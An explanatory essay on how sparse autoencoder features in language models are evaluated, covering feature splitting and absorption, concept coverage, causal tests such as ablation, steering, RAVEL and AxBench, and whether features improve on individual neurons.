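Splitting lowers sensitivity to the broad concept even when every feature works perfectly. Suppose 1,000 tokens begin with L, 700 of them in lowercase. A feature for lowercase L has a sensitivity of 70% for "begins with L" and a feature for uppercase L has 30%, yet between them they miss nothing. Measured against its own narrower concept, each scores 100%. (Whether the broad or the narrow feature is the right unit is a question about what it means to have one meaning.)

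Clean splitting of this kind should not lower a feature's score on Tian and colleagues' test, because a lowercase feature would be tested only on lowercase texts. So it can explain the decline they found only where the narrower concept is too subtle to recognise from 15 examples.

### Absorption

Feature absorption is a worse problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *A is for Absorption* for cases where a general feature doesn't fire on certain inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. The general feature then stands for something like "begins with S, except for a few words", and its firings don't show which words are the exceptions.

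The sparsity penalty causes this. If the network represents "begins with S" and "is the word 'short'" as two directions d₀ and d₁, of length one and at right angles, then its activity on the word "short" is d₀ + d₁, because "short" also begins with S. An SAE can reconstruct this activity perfectly in two ways. It can use a separate feature for each concept, both firing at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. Or it can give its "short" feature the combined direction (d₀ + d₁)/√2 and fire only that feature, for a total strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises the total strength, so it favours the second way, which leaves the S feature silent on "short".

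In their toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues had the general concept occur on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. At those rates the two solutions compare as follows:

| Input | Share of inputs | Total strength, separate features | Total strength, absorption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begins with S, but is not "short" | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Is "short" | 5% | 2 | 1.41 |
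| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, so training favours the one with the lower average. The encoder can reach it just by subtracting the "short" direction when it computes the strength of the S feature, which brings that strength to zero on "short". The S feature then has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 80%.

The trained SAE did this. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a companion post on the same experiment, reports that when both concepts were present, the general feature had an activation of 0 and the specific feature had an activation of 1.42. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered both correctly. Absorption could still occur when the specific concept sometimes appeared without the general one, if the sparsity penalty was strong enough.

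The post also describes a milder form, partial absorption. When the strength of the general concept varied slightly between inputs, its feature sometimes fired at about 0.2 when it should have fired at 1. This would be a success if we counted every firing above zero, but rounding weak firings down to zero, Templeton and colleagues' remedy for poor specificity, would turn it into a miss.

Forcing the encoder and decoder to share their weights removed absorption in the toy networks, but it made reconstruction somewhat worse once the concepts were in superposition. The post includes no test of this on a real language model.

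Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. In one SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 fires on tokens that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect, is 0.81. The feature does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead.

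To show that feature 1085 represented the first letter of "short" in place of feature 6510, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the layer's activity signals "begins with S". Feature 1085 points only slightly in that direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount in that direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other feature had an effect nearly as large. When they first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, setting it to zero no longer had this effect. So the feature for the word "short" also contained the information about the letter S.

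### Testing against a list of known concepts

The first letter of a word makes a good test because anyone can label it correctly. With these labels, researchers can start from the concept and look for the features that detect it. The usual method is sparse probing, which Chanin and colleagues take from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Researchers train a linear probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep the k features with the largest weights. They then train a second probe on those k features alone to measure how well the features jointly detect the concept.

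With k = 1 this measures the best single feature, and raising k reveals splitting. For the letter L in one dictionary, adding a second feature raised F1 sharply, because one feature fires on lowercase L and the other on uppercase. For the letter N, F1 barely changed. Chanin and colleagues count any increase in F1 of more than 0.03 as a split. They chose this threshold by looking at examples, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses it.

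They tested all 26 letters on every residual-stream SAE in the collection with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. No SAE's features matched a linear probe, so the features missed some of the information present in the layer. Features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few features active at a time, and the reverse in SAEs with many. This agrees with Tian and colleagues' finding about sensitivity, and also shows that higher sensitivity comes with lower specificity.

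Low recall can have causes other than absorption, so Chanin and colleagues measured absorption separately. They looked for tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of a letter's main features fired. Then they estimated how much each of the other features contributed to the model's spelling of that token. If one feature contributed far more than any other, and its direction overlapped with the probe's, they counted the token as absorbed. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

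*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses a small example to distinguish recall from absorption rate. A feature fires on seven of ten words that begin with S, and other features account for the remaining three, so its recall is 70% and its absorption rate is 30%. If no other feature had accounted for those three words, recall would still be 70%, but absorption would be zero and the dictionary would have lost the information that they begin with S.

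Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their figures underestimates because the method ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorption. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter's identity to a later token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out a larger limitation, which is that the tests on trained models all concern first-letter spelling. The toy argument applies to any pair of concepts where one implies the other, as "dog" implies "animal", so absorption is probably common elsewhere, but spelling tests can't show how common.

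### A missing feature is different from an insensitive one

Sensitivity can only be measured for features that a dictionary contains, and a dictionary of highly sensitive features might still have none for the concept one cares about. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses this as the probability that the SAE finds a feature, given that the feature is important. Of 22 safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues had listed from their smallest dictionary, it found counterparts for only 7 in the list from the largest. A reader replied that the lists were never meant to be complete and bet, with 80% confidence, that a proper search would turn up more. The count is therefore weak evidence about the dictionaries themselves.

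Templeton and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming one member of a category, such as a particular physicist, and took the five features that fired most strongly on the phrase's last token. They had the model describe these features, and a person judged whether any description singled out that member. Sonnet can list every London borough, but the dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

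Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended mostly on how often the training text mentions the concept. A dictionary was more likely than not to have one once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of the dictionary's features that ever fire. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features ever fired, so the threshold was slightly rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion features that fire. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar result for labelled photographs of birds. Purple underparts were so rare that the SAE learned no feature for them, and none of the four pictures retrieved for that label showed any.

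A wider dictionary therefore covers rarer concepts, but its features are less sensitive on average and absorption is more common. Anthropic's researchers guess that a dictionary would need at least a hundred times more features to cover details Claude has learned, such as individual San Francisco coffee shops.

A dictionary may represent a concept through a combination of features even when no single feature stands for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. The bird study found that groups of features matched the labelled attributes better than single features did. But people can't always recognise what such a group represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case in GPT-2 small where a simple fact about the order of names in a sentence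 is spread over at least ten features, each firing on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

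## Causal effect: does the feature change what the model does?

A feature can fire on exactly the right text without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the feature's strength and see whether and how the output changes.

This gives independent evidence because the SAE never sees the output. As Bricken and colleagues point out, its training uses only the activity of the MLP layer, so nothing in the training rewards a feature for having sensible effects on the next token. If a feature that fires on Arabic script also makes the model more likely to write Arabic script, the SAE's training cannot have built that in. (The argument is weaker for transcoders, since their training does use the layer's output.)

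### Three tests of the Arabic feature

The cheapest test needs no text at all. A language model's last step gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Bricken and colleagues calculated how much each feature adds to each logit:

wᵢ = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and W_down is the MLP layer's output matrix. The matrices π and L approximate the layer norm, a rescaling step before the logits, and W_unembed turns the result into the feature's logit weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between the weights matter. The researchers therefore shifted each feature's weights to give them a median of zero.

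For the Arabic feature, most tokens have weights close to zero. A small separate group has much higher weights, and it appears to consist of Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them.

Bricken and colleagues list three ways that logit weights could overstate how much the model uses a feature. The weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by the feature's actual activations. The feature might fire only where other features make the same tokens extremely unlikely. Or the approximation of the layer norm might be poor.

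How much a feature changes a token's probability depends on how strongly the feature fires and how likely the token would be without it. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to a token's logit per unit of strength. At a strength of 5, it adds 2.5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 12. At a strength of 0.1, it multiplies them by only 1.05. If the token's probability would otherwise be one in a million, even a strength of 5 raises it only to about twelve in a million.

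Ablation avoids all three problems because it uses the real model on real text. The researchers ran a text through the model as far as the MLP layer, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution at every token, and ran the rest of the model. They compared the probability of each actual next token with and without the feature. Removing the feature made the Arabic tokens less likely, and the effect was larger where the feature fired more strongly. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

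The third test was to hold the feature at its highest observed strength while the model generated text. The prompt was the numbers from 1 to 10, and the model wrote Arabic script instead of the obvious continuation.

### Why deeper models are harder

In a model with more than one layer, a feature's effect on the logits is not simply proportional to its strength, because changes to the feature pass through further attention and MLP layers whose response depends on the rest of the text. The same change can therefore have different effects at different places in the text.

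Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how different. They took texts on which a feature fires, removed the feature from each, and recorded the resulting change in all the logits. They scaled each change to length one, which gives a direction vᵢ for text i, and averaged the similarity of every pair among the n texts:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ vᵢ · vₖ, summed over all i ≠ k

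C is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction, and close to zero if the directions are unrelated. With SAEs halfway through Gemma 2 2B, few features came close to having a consistent direction.

The effects of features involved in recalling facts about cities often stayed within a few directions, while those of features active during copying or rule-following were mostly scattered. This makes sense for copying, because removing a feature that helps the model repeat a word from earlier in the prompt will affect the word "enlarged" in one prompt and some other word in the next. No list of tokens could describe what such a feature does, so its logit weights would be a poor guide to it.

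### Necessary, sufficient and selective

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for some behaviour. Steering tests whether the feature is sufficient, in the loose sense that raising it produces the behaviour while the rest of the model works as usual. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, notes that steering a few features may be enough to change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. Setting features to zero removes the concept's influence only if researchers have found every feature that carries it.

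The size of an effect also needs a comparison, since removing almost anything from a network does some damage. Hoang and colleagues tested a model on a task where it has to give the label that its prompt attaches to certain trigger words. They found nine features in one SAE that were active on nearly every example. Removing all nine cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead removed random sets of nine features that fire about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 sets. The nine features clearly matter as a group, although this doesn't show that each one does. For a copying task and a different SAE, accuracy fell to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the random sets, which is a tiny difference despite its overwhelming statistical significance.

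Neither result shows that the features are selective, meaning that they affect only this behaviour. In the SAE with the nine features, Hoang and colleagues found five features for the copying task, and the reported overlap implies that four of those five are among the nine. Removing the nine would probably damage copying as well.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows that a random control can miss a lack of selectivity. In five language models, for most tasks, removing the task's circuit of attention heads and whole MLP blocks did more harm than removing a random set of the same size. But removing the circuit for a different task did about as much harm. Averaged over tasks and models, the effects of removing the two circuits differed by 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the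 same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for everything. A fair test of selectivity therefore has to include other behaviours that the intervention could have damaged.

Causal effects are easy to test in a toy network whose true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) presents inputs on which only one true feature is active, removes the matching SAE feature, and compares the drop in the intended output with the average change in the other outputs. The paper also reports a bug in its steering code, which assumed that an SAE feature always points in the same direction as the true feature. In one test they pointed in opposite directions, so the code steered the wrong way, the network's final ReLU cut off the result, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

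For real models, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) separately measures whether steering has a consistent direction across contexts and how much it changes other features.

### RAVEL: moving Paris to Japan

The best-known test of selectivity is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has several attributes. A city, for instance, has a country, a language and a continent.

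Suppose researchers think certain features encode a city's country. They run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the strengths of those features. Then they run it on "Paris is in the country of" and replace the features' strengths on the word "Paris" with the ones from Tokyo. If the model outputs "Japan", the features pass the *cause* test. Next they make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the model still outputs "French", the features pass the *isolation* test. The cause score is the share of cause tests passed over many pairs of cities. The isolation score is the share of tests passed for attributes that should not change, and the final score is the average of the two.

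Most possible interventions set a network's activity to values that no input would produce. RAVEL takes its replacement values from a real run of the model, so each feature is at least set to a strength that some input produces.

An intervention that did nothing would get a final score of about 50%, with zero for cause and nearly 100% for isolation, because the benchmark uses questions the model already answers correctly. Replacing all the activity on "Paris" with the activity on "Tokyo", which ought to change every attribute, scored about 40%. In Llama 2 7B, SAE features scored 48.6% on entities held out from training and 46.8% on held-out prompts, slightly worse than doing nothing. The best method scored 60.1% on held-out entities and 65.6% on held-out prompts. It learns directions from examples of the desired answers and trains for cause and isolation together.

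Several factors may help explain the SAE's poor result. Huang and colleagues chose its features with a classifier that predicts the attribute from the features' strengths, so the features they tested for causal effect had been selected for how well they detect the attribute. They also note that the intervention is only as faithful as the SAE's reconstruction, a problem that the competing methods do not have. And some attributes may be impossible to separate because the model itself ties them together. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, so the features may not be to blame if changing Paris's country to Japan also changes its language to Japanese.

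### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

The Arabic feature both fires on Arabic and promotes Arabic, because Arabic text usually continues in Arabic. Other useful features will often fire on one thing and promote another, since a language model predicts what comes next.

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on the names of months, but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. Closer inspection showed that the feature fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is a natural continuation. The effect therefore fits the feature, but someone who had labelled it "months" and expected steering to produce more months would have called the test a failure.

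They found this by measuring the effects of every feature in the dictionary. They steered the model with the feature, collected 896 short continuations, and fed these back through the model to see which SAE features fired more than on ordinary output. The feature that increases most isn't always the relevant one. For the months feature, it was one with no clear meaning that fires on 45% of tokens.

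*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines two scores to measure the distinction. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most according to its logit weights.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list. It is high when the feature fires on the same tokens it promotes.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature far above its usual strength. They pick out the token from the list that the model now ranks highest and calculate

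P = (1 − r / |V|) p

where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It is high if steering really does promote what the logit weights predict.

In samples of 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. One early feature, with an input score of 0.82, fires on the word "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its list. Steering it moderately had no effect, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering a late feature with an input score of zero and an output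 score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

This is good evidence that features which detect a concept often fail to steer towards it. But the input score is a narrow measure of detection, and a feature can score low while still detecting something. The months feature detects a kind of date very well, but its input score would be near zero because it promotes different tokens from the ones it fires on. The logit weights are also less reliable in early layers, since they skip all the layers between the feature and the output, though Arad and colleagues found that many early features still had coherent token lists.

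If neither the firing examples nor the logit weights show what a feature does, one could look at what it connects to. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two transcoder features that seem alike. Both fire on the word "green" and on code about the colour green, promote words for green, and are active when the model reads a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changes the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other has no effect.

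The two features influence different later features. The one that seemed inactive feeds into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. The other feeds into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when the question is about hex codes, and a test confirmed it. When the researchers inhibited that feature and asked for the hex value of green, the model gave the code for blue.

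The next test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the feature that changed the behaviour first, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
| --- | --- |
| Top examples | 0.457 |
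| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose them to be confusing. Still, the top examples, which people normally use to label features, were barely better than guessing. A feature's firing pattern provably doesn't determine its causal effect, and in this case it hardly helped predict that effect. Downstream connections help, but they leave most of the problem unsolved.

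### AxBench and the replies to it

Researchers began to dispute whether SAE features are useful for steering when *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with much simpler methods. The benchmark takes concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features for Gemma 2 and tests detection and steering. In the detection test, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. In the steering test, it has to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

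A language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. The detection score below is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, and chance is 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
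| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, a simple method, beat the SAE on both tasks. It finds a direction by averaging the model's activity over texts with the concept and subtracting the average over texts without it.

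The two SAE rows are more informative about features. Using labelled texts to choose the feature that best detects the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe, which does not use an SAE, is also excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAE's results, since automated descriptions tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

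Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. They reran it on Gemma 2 9B without the features that had low output scores. The SAE's score rose from the published 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.140 to 0.470 at another. LoRA had scored about 0.6 at both layers, and prompting about 1.07.

Only part of this improvement comes from choosing better features. Their rerun already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without any filter, which they attributed to different instructions or an unstable language-model grader. These higher unfiltered scores account for most of the gain at the second layer. Discarding a feature also discards its concept, so the filtered scores cover only the concepts on which steering was likely to work, while the other methods' scores cover all of them.

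Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels. They used a variant of the F1 score to match features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA's published score, though it remained behind prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so part of the gain may come from concepts that are easier to write about.

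Their most surprising result is that leaving the output score out of feature selection made steering only slightly worse. Features that were good at detecting a topic were mostly good at steering towards it, which seems to contradict both AxBench and Arad and colleagues. The kind of concept probably explains the difference. A post about baseball usually stays about baseball, and Arabic text usually continues in Arabic, so a feature that detects either one is likely to promote it too. This is less likely for a feature that detects the word "primary", because that word is rarely followed by itself.

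A feature that steers a model less well than a prompt may still be a good explanation, since developers train these models to follow prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a label isn't an accident of the dataset. The comparison with difference in means is more worrying for that use, because it suggests that SAE features are often not the directions through which a concept most influences the model.

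On nine topics, Chalnev and colleagues compared steering a model with a feature's own direction and steering it with a direction built to raise that feature in the text the model goes on to write. The score was a topic grade multiplied by a coherence grade, each between 0 and 1. The features' own directions scored 0.13 on average, and the constructed ones scored 0.36. For London, the feature's own direction scored 0.006 and never made the model mention the city, even at high strengths, while the constructed direction scored 0.54.

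### When an intervention misleads

Researchers often push a feature well beyond the strengths it reaches on real text to get a visible effect. The result may show more about how the model breaks than about what the feature normally does. Wu and colleagues found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that the apparent meaning of a feature can change with the strength. In the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B, one feature's top examples are disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added different multiples of its direction to the model's activity while asking it questions about itself:

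| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of a disclaimer feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. At +500, however, the model began to talk like a contemplative philosopher. For scale, the model's activation vector at that layer has an average length of about 1,577 on the test prompts.

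The model was partly breaking down at +500. A standard check for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of its answers, but their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal, and only 12 of 96 were free of repeated phrases. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gives clearer evidence. When the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of it, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers and the model started to speak as "we" in all of them, with almost no loss of variety. So a feature can have a coherent effect that its label doesn't predict, but confirming this requires checking for repeated phrases and reduced vocabulary as well.

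Ablation has the opposite weakness. Removing a feature may not change a behaviour it contributes to, because other features do the same job. Several other features also represent Arabic, so removing the Arabic feature would not remove all of the model's information that the text is in Arabic.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they subtracted any one of them at −500, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three at once, 7 of 72 answers were recipes with the right layout but meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. The same failure occurred in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions that distorted the activity by the same amount, and in none of 360 answers with five other sets of three features.

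Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another. Their controls show that not every disturbance of that size would have the same result. But they subtracted a fixed amount whether or not the features were active, and a feature for cosmic wonder seems unlikely to normally contribute much to a tomato soup recipe. The experiment shows that the three directions interact, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses them together to write recipes. Setting the features to zero where they are active would test that more directly.

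The last difficulty is that the SAE's reconstruction x̂ never quite equals the real activity x, and the difference e = x − x̂ can affect the model's output. If researchers remove a feature, pass the edited reconstruction to the rest of the model and compare the result with a normal run, they measure the combined effect of losing the feature and losing e.

There are two ways around this. One is to compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so that e is missing from both. Hoang and colleagues did this when they measured the directions of features' effects. The other is to add e back after the edit, as they did when they removed nine features together, and as Jørgensen and Hansen did for steering. With this correction, setting feature i to zero amounts to

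x_new = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

which takes the feature's contribution out of the real activity and leaves everything else alone. The formulas that Arad and colleagues give for the output score do neither. They compare a steered reconstruction with the unmodified model, so some of the measured change may come from the missing e.

Adding e back makes the comparison fair, but it also restores whatever the SAE failed to capture. If part of the information about Arabic script is in e, the model can still use it after researchers remove every Arabic feature in the dictionary. An ablation with no effect can therefore mean that the model doesn't use the concept, that other features compensate for the ablated one, or that the SAE never captured the part the model uses.

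## Not a single neuron: does the decomposition add anything?

The Arabic script feature could be specific, sensitive and causally effective and still be a copy of one of the layer's 512 neurons. Training the sparse autoencoder would then have been wasted effort, because anyone browsing the neurons would have found the same thing. The fourth test checks whether the method found something that can't be found by inspecting individual neurons.

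Checking that a feature isn't a single neuron doesn't establish whether the feature is good. A random direction in the layer's activity would pass this check, and a good feature can fail it because a network can have a neuron dedicated to one concept. Gurnee and colleagues show one neuron that responds only to French, alongside another that responds to six unrelated phrases. A concept can also have its own neuron in one network but not in another. Bricken and colleagues had found a base64 neuron in an earlier model with a different architecture, but no neuron in their 2023 model matches the base64 feature.

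### Looking for an Arabic neuron

They looked for an Arabic neuron in three ways. First they searched the 20 texts on which each neuron fires most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic in its top 20, which consisted of one Arabic text, eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic. This search would miss a neuron that fires on Arabic only moderately.

The feature's direction has one coefficient for each neuron, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. A feature that copied a neuron would therefore have one coefficient near 1 and the rest near zero. The Arabic feature has 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in size, while a random direction in 512 dimensions would have about 12. The three largest are negative, so the feature lowers those neurons' activity in the reconstruction. The feature is a little more concentrated than a random direction, but far from a single neuron.

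The coefficients don't show whether the decomposition adds anything, because the neurons could be cancelling each other out. Suppose one neuron fires on Arabic and on several other things, and the remaining neurons mostly cancel its response to the other things. The feature would then be a more specific version of a neuron that researchers could have found without the decomposition.

To check for this, Bricken and colleagues found the neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature's over about 40 million examples. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean, and its effect on Arabic tokens is close to zero. They point out that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron under superposition, because a text is rarely in two languages at once.

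They trusted the correlation more than the coefficients. In earlier experiments, they had occasionally found a similar-looking neuron by correlation but not by the coefficients, perhaps because neurons operate on different scales. A coefficient measures how much activity the feature adds to a neuron. If a neuron's activity never rises above 0.1, its coefficient will be small even if it fires exactly when the feature does. Its correlation with the feature can still be high, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

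The other three features gave similar results. The last column below compares each feature with its best match in a second model, which had the same design and training data but different random starting weights.

| Feature | What its most correlated neuron responds to | Correlation with that neuron | Correlation with a feature in the second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic script | Many non-English languages | Low | 0.91 |
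| DNA | Mostly other text | Not given | 0.92 |
| Base64 | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | The same neuron as for Arabic | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Each feature correlates much more strongly with a feature in another network than with any neuron in its own. But a neuron that correlates weakly with a feature may still respond to the same concept. For example, a neuron could fire every time the base64 feature does and still have a correlation of only 0.18 with it, if 97% of the neuron's firings were on other things. This assumes that both are either on or off, and rarely on.

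### How high a correlation is high?

Templeton and colleagues repeated the check on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAEs decompose the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, so a feature could simply match one neuron in any earlier layer. They correlated a random sample of features from the 1-million-feature dictionary with every neuron in every preceding layer. For 82% of the features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less. When they inspected the best-matching neurons for some of the features, they found almost no resemblance in meaning.

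*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is a very high correlation. It estimates that Sonnet has about 240,000 neurons before the layer in question. When random activity was simulated for that many neurons, the highest correlation never reached 0.02. On this view, the features are far more closely related to individual neurons than chance would explain.

The objection is right about chance but doesn't show that the neurons could replace the features. By the same on-or-off approximation, a neuron that fires whenever the feature does will have a correlation of 0.3 with it if the feature is active on only 9% of the tokens where the neuron fires. The neuron is clearly related to the feature, but a researcher who took its firing as a sign of the concept would be wrong 91% of the time. The chance level also depends on how rarely the units fire. If a feature and a neuron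 each fire on 10 of 100,000 tokens, firing together on just one token by chance produces a correlation of about 0.1.

The cutoff doesn't distinguish among the other 18% of features. Some may have a correlation of 0.35 with their best neuron, and others may be near-copies of theirs.

### Are features easier to understand?

Features could differ from neurons without being any better. In Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which suggests that features are much better.

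Bricken and colleagues also ran an automated test that used the model's output. Claude had already written a description of each unit from the texts on which it fired. Using only this description, Claude had to decide whether a token was one the unit strongly promotes or a random one. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence because neither the SAE nor the descriptions had used the unit's effect on the output. However, the test excluded 460 of the 4,096 features, which fired on less than one token in a million or not at all.

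Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Sonnet. They examined 50 random features and 50 random neurons, and the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. In a separate automated comparison of 100 of each, Claude 3 Opus predicted the features' activity significantly better than the neurons'.

All of these comparisons examine one unit at a time for what it means across all kinds of text. Someone who wants to know how a model performs a particular task would instead ask how many units the explanation needs.

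### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked that question about subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activity and ran the model:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

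Here "nothing" means that every unit is fixed at its average. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone fully restores the model's preference. Completeness uses the same formula, but fixes the circuit's units at their averages and leaves the rest of the model running. It should be 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task if the circuit is complete.

A circuit of about 200 of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect on both scores. Two changes to the usual procedure made neurons perform as well as SAE features.

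The first was to read the neurons before the layer's final matrix mixes them. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives training a reason to line up meaningful quantities with individual neurons. Training has no such reason to line them up with individual numbers in the mixed output. (Bricken and colleagues had already read the neurons before the mixing, so their comparison doesn't have this problem.)

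The second change was in how the neurons were chosen. Ablating each of hundreds of thousands of neurons separately would be too slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves the neuron in small steps from its activity on "The secretary near the cars" to its activity on "The secretaries near the cars" and averages the gradient over those steps. This estimate can be noisy in deep models. A newer method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values, which makes the rest simple enough to get a good estimate from one gradient calculation. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits with integrated gradients, but about the same size with RelP. The final tests used the model with nothing frozen.

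Neurons also worked for a task that needs two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted those 23 into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

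They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the automated descriptions need improvement. They also excluded 12 neurons from the reasoning circuits by hand.

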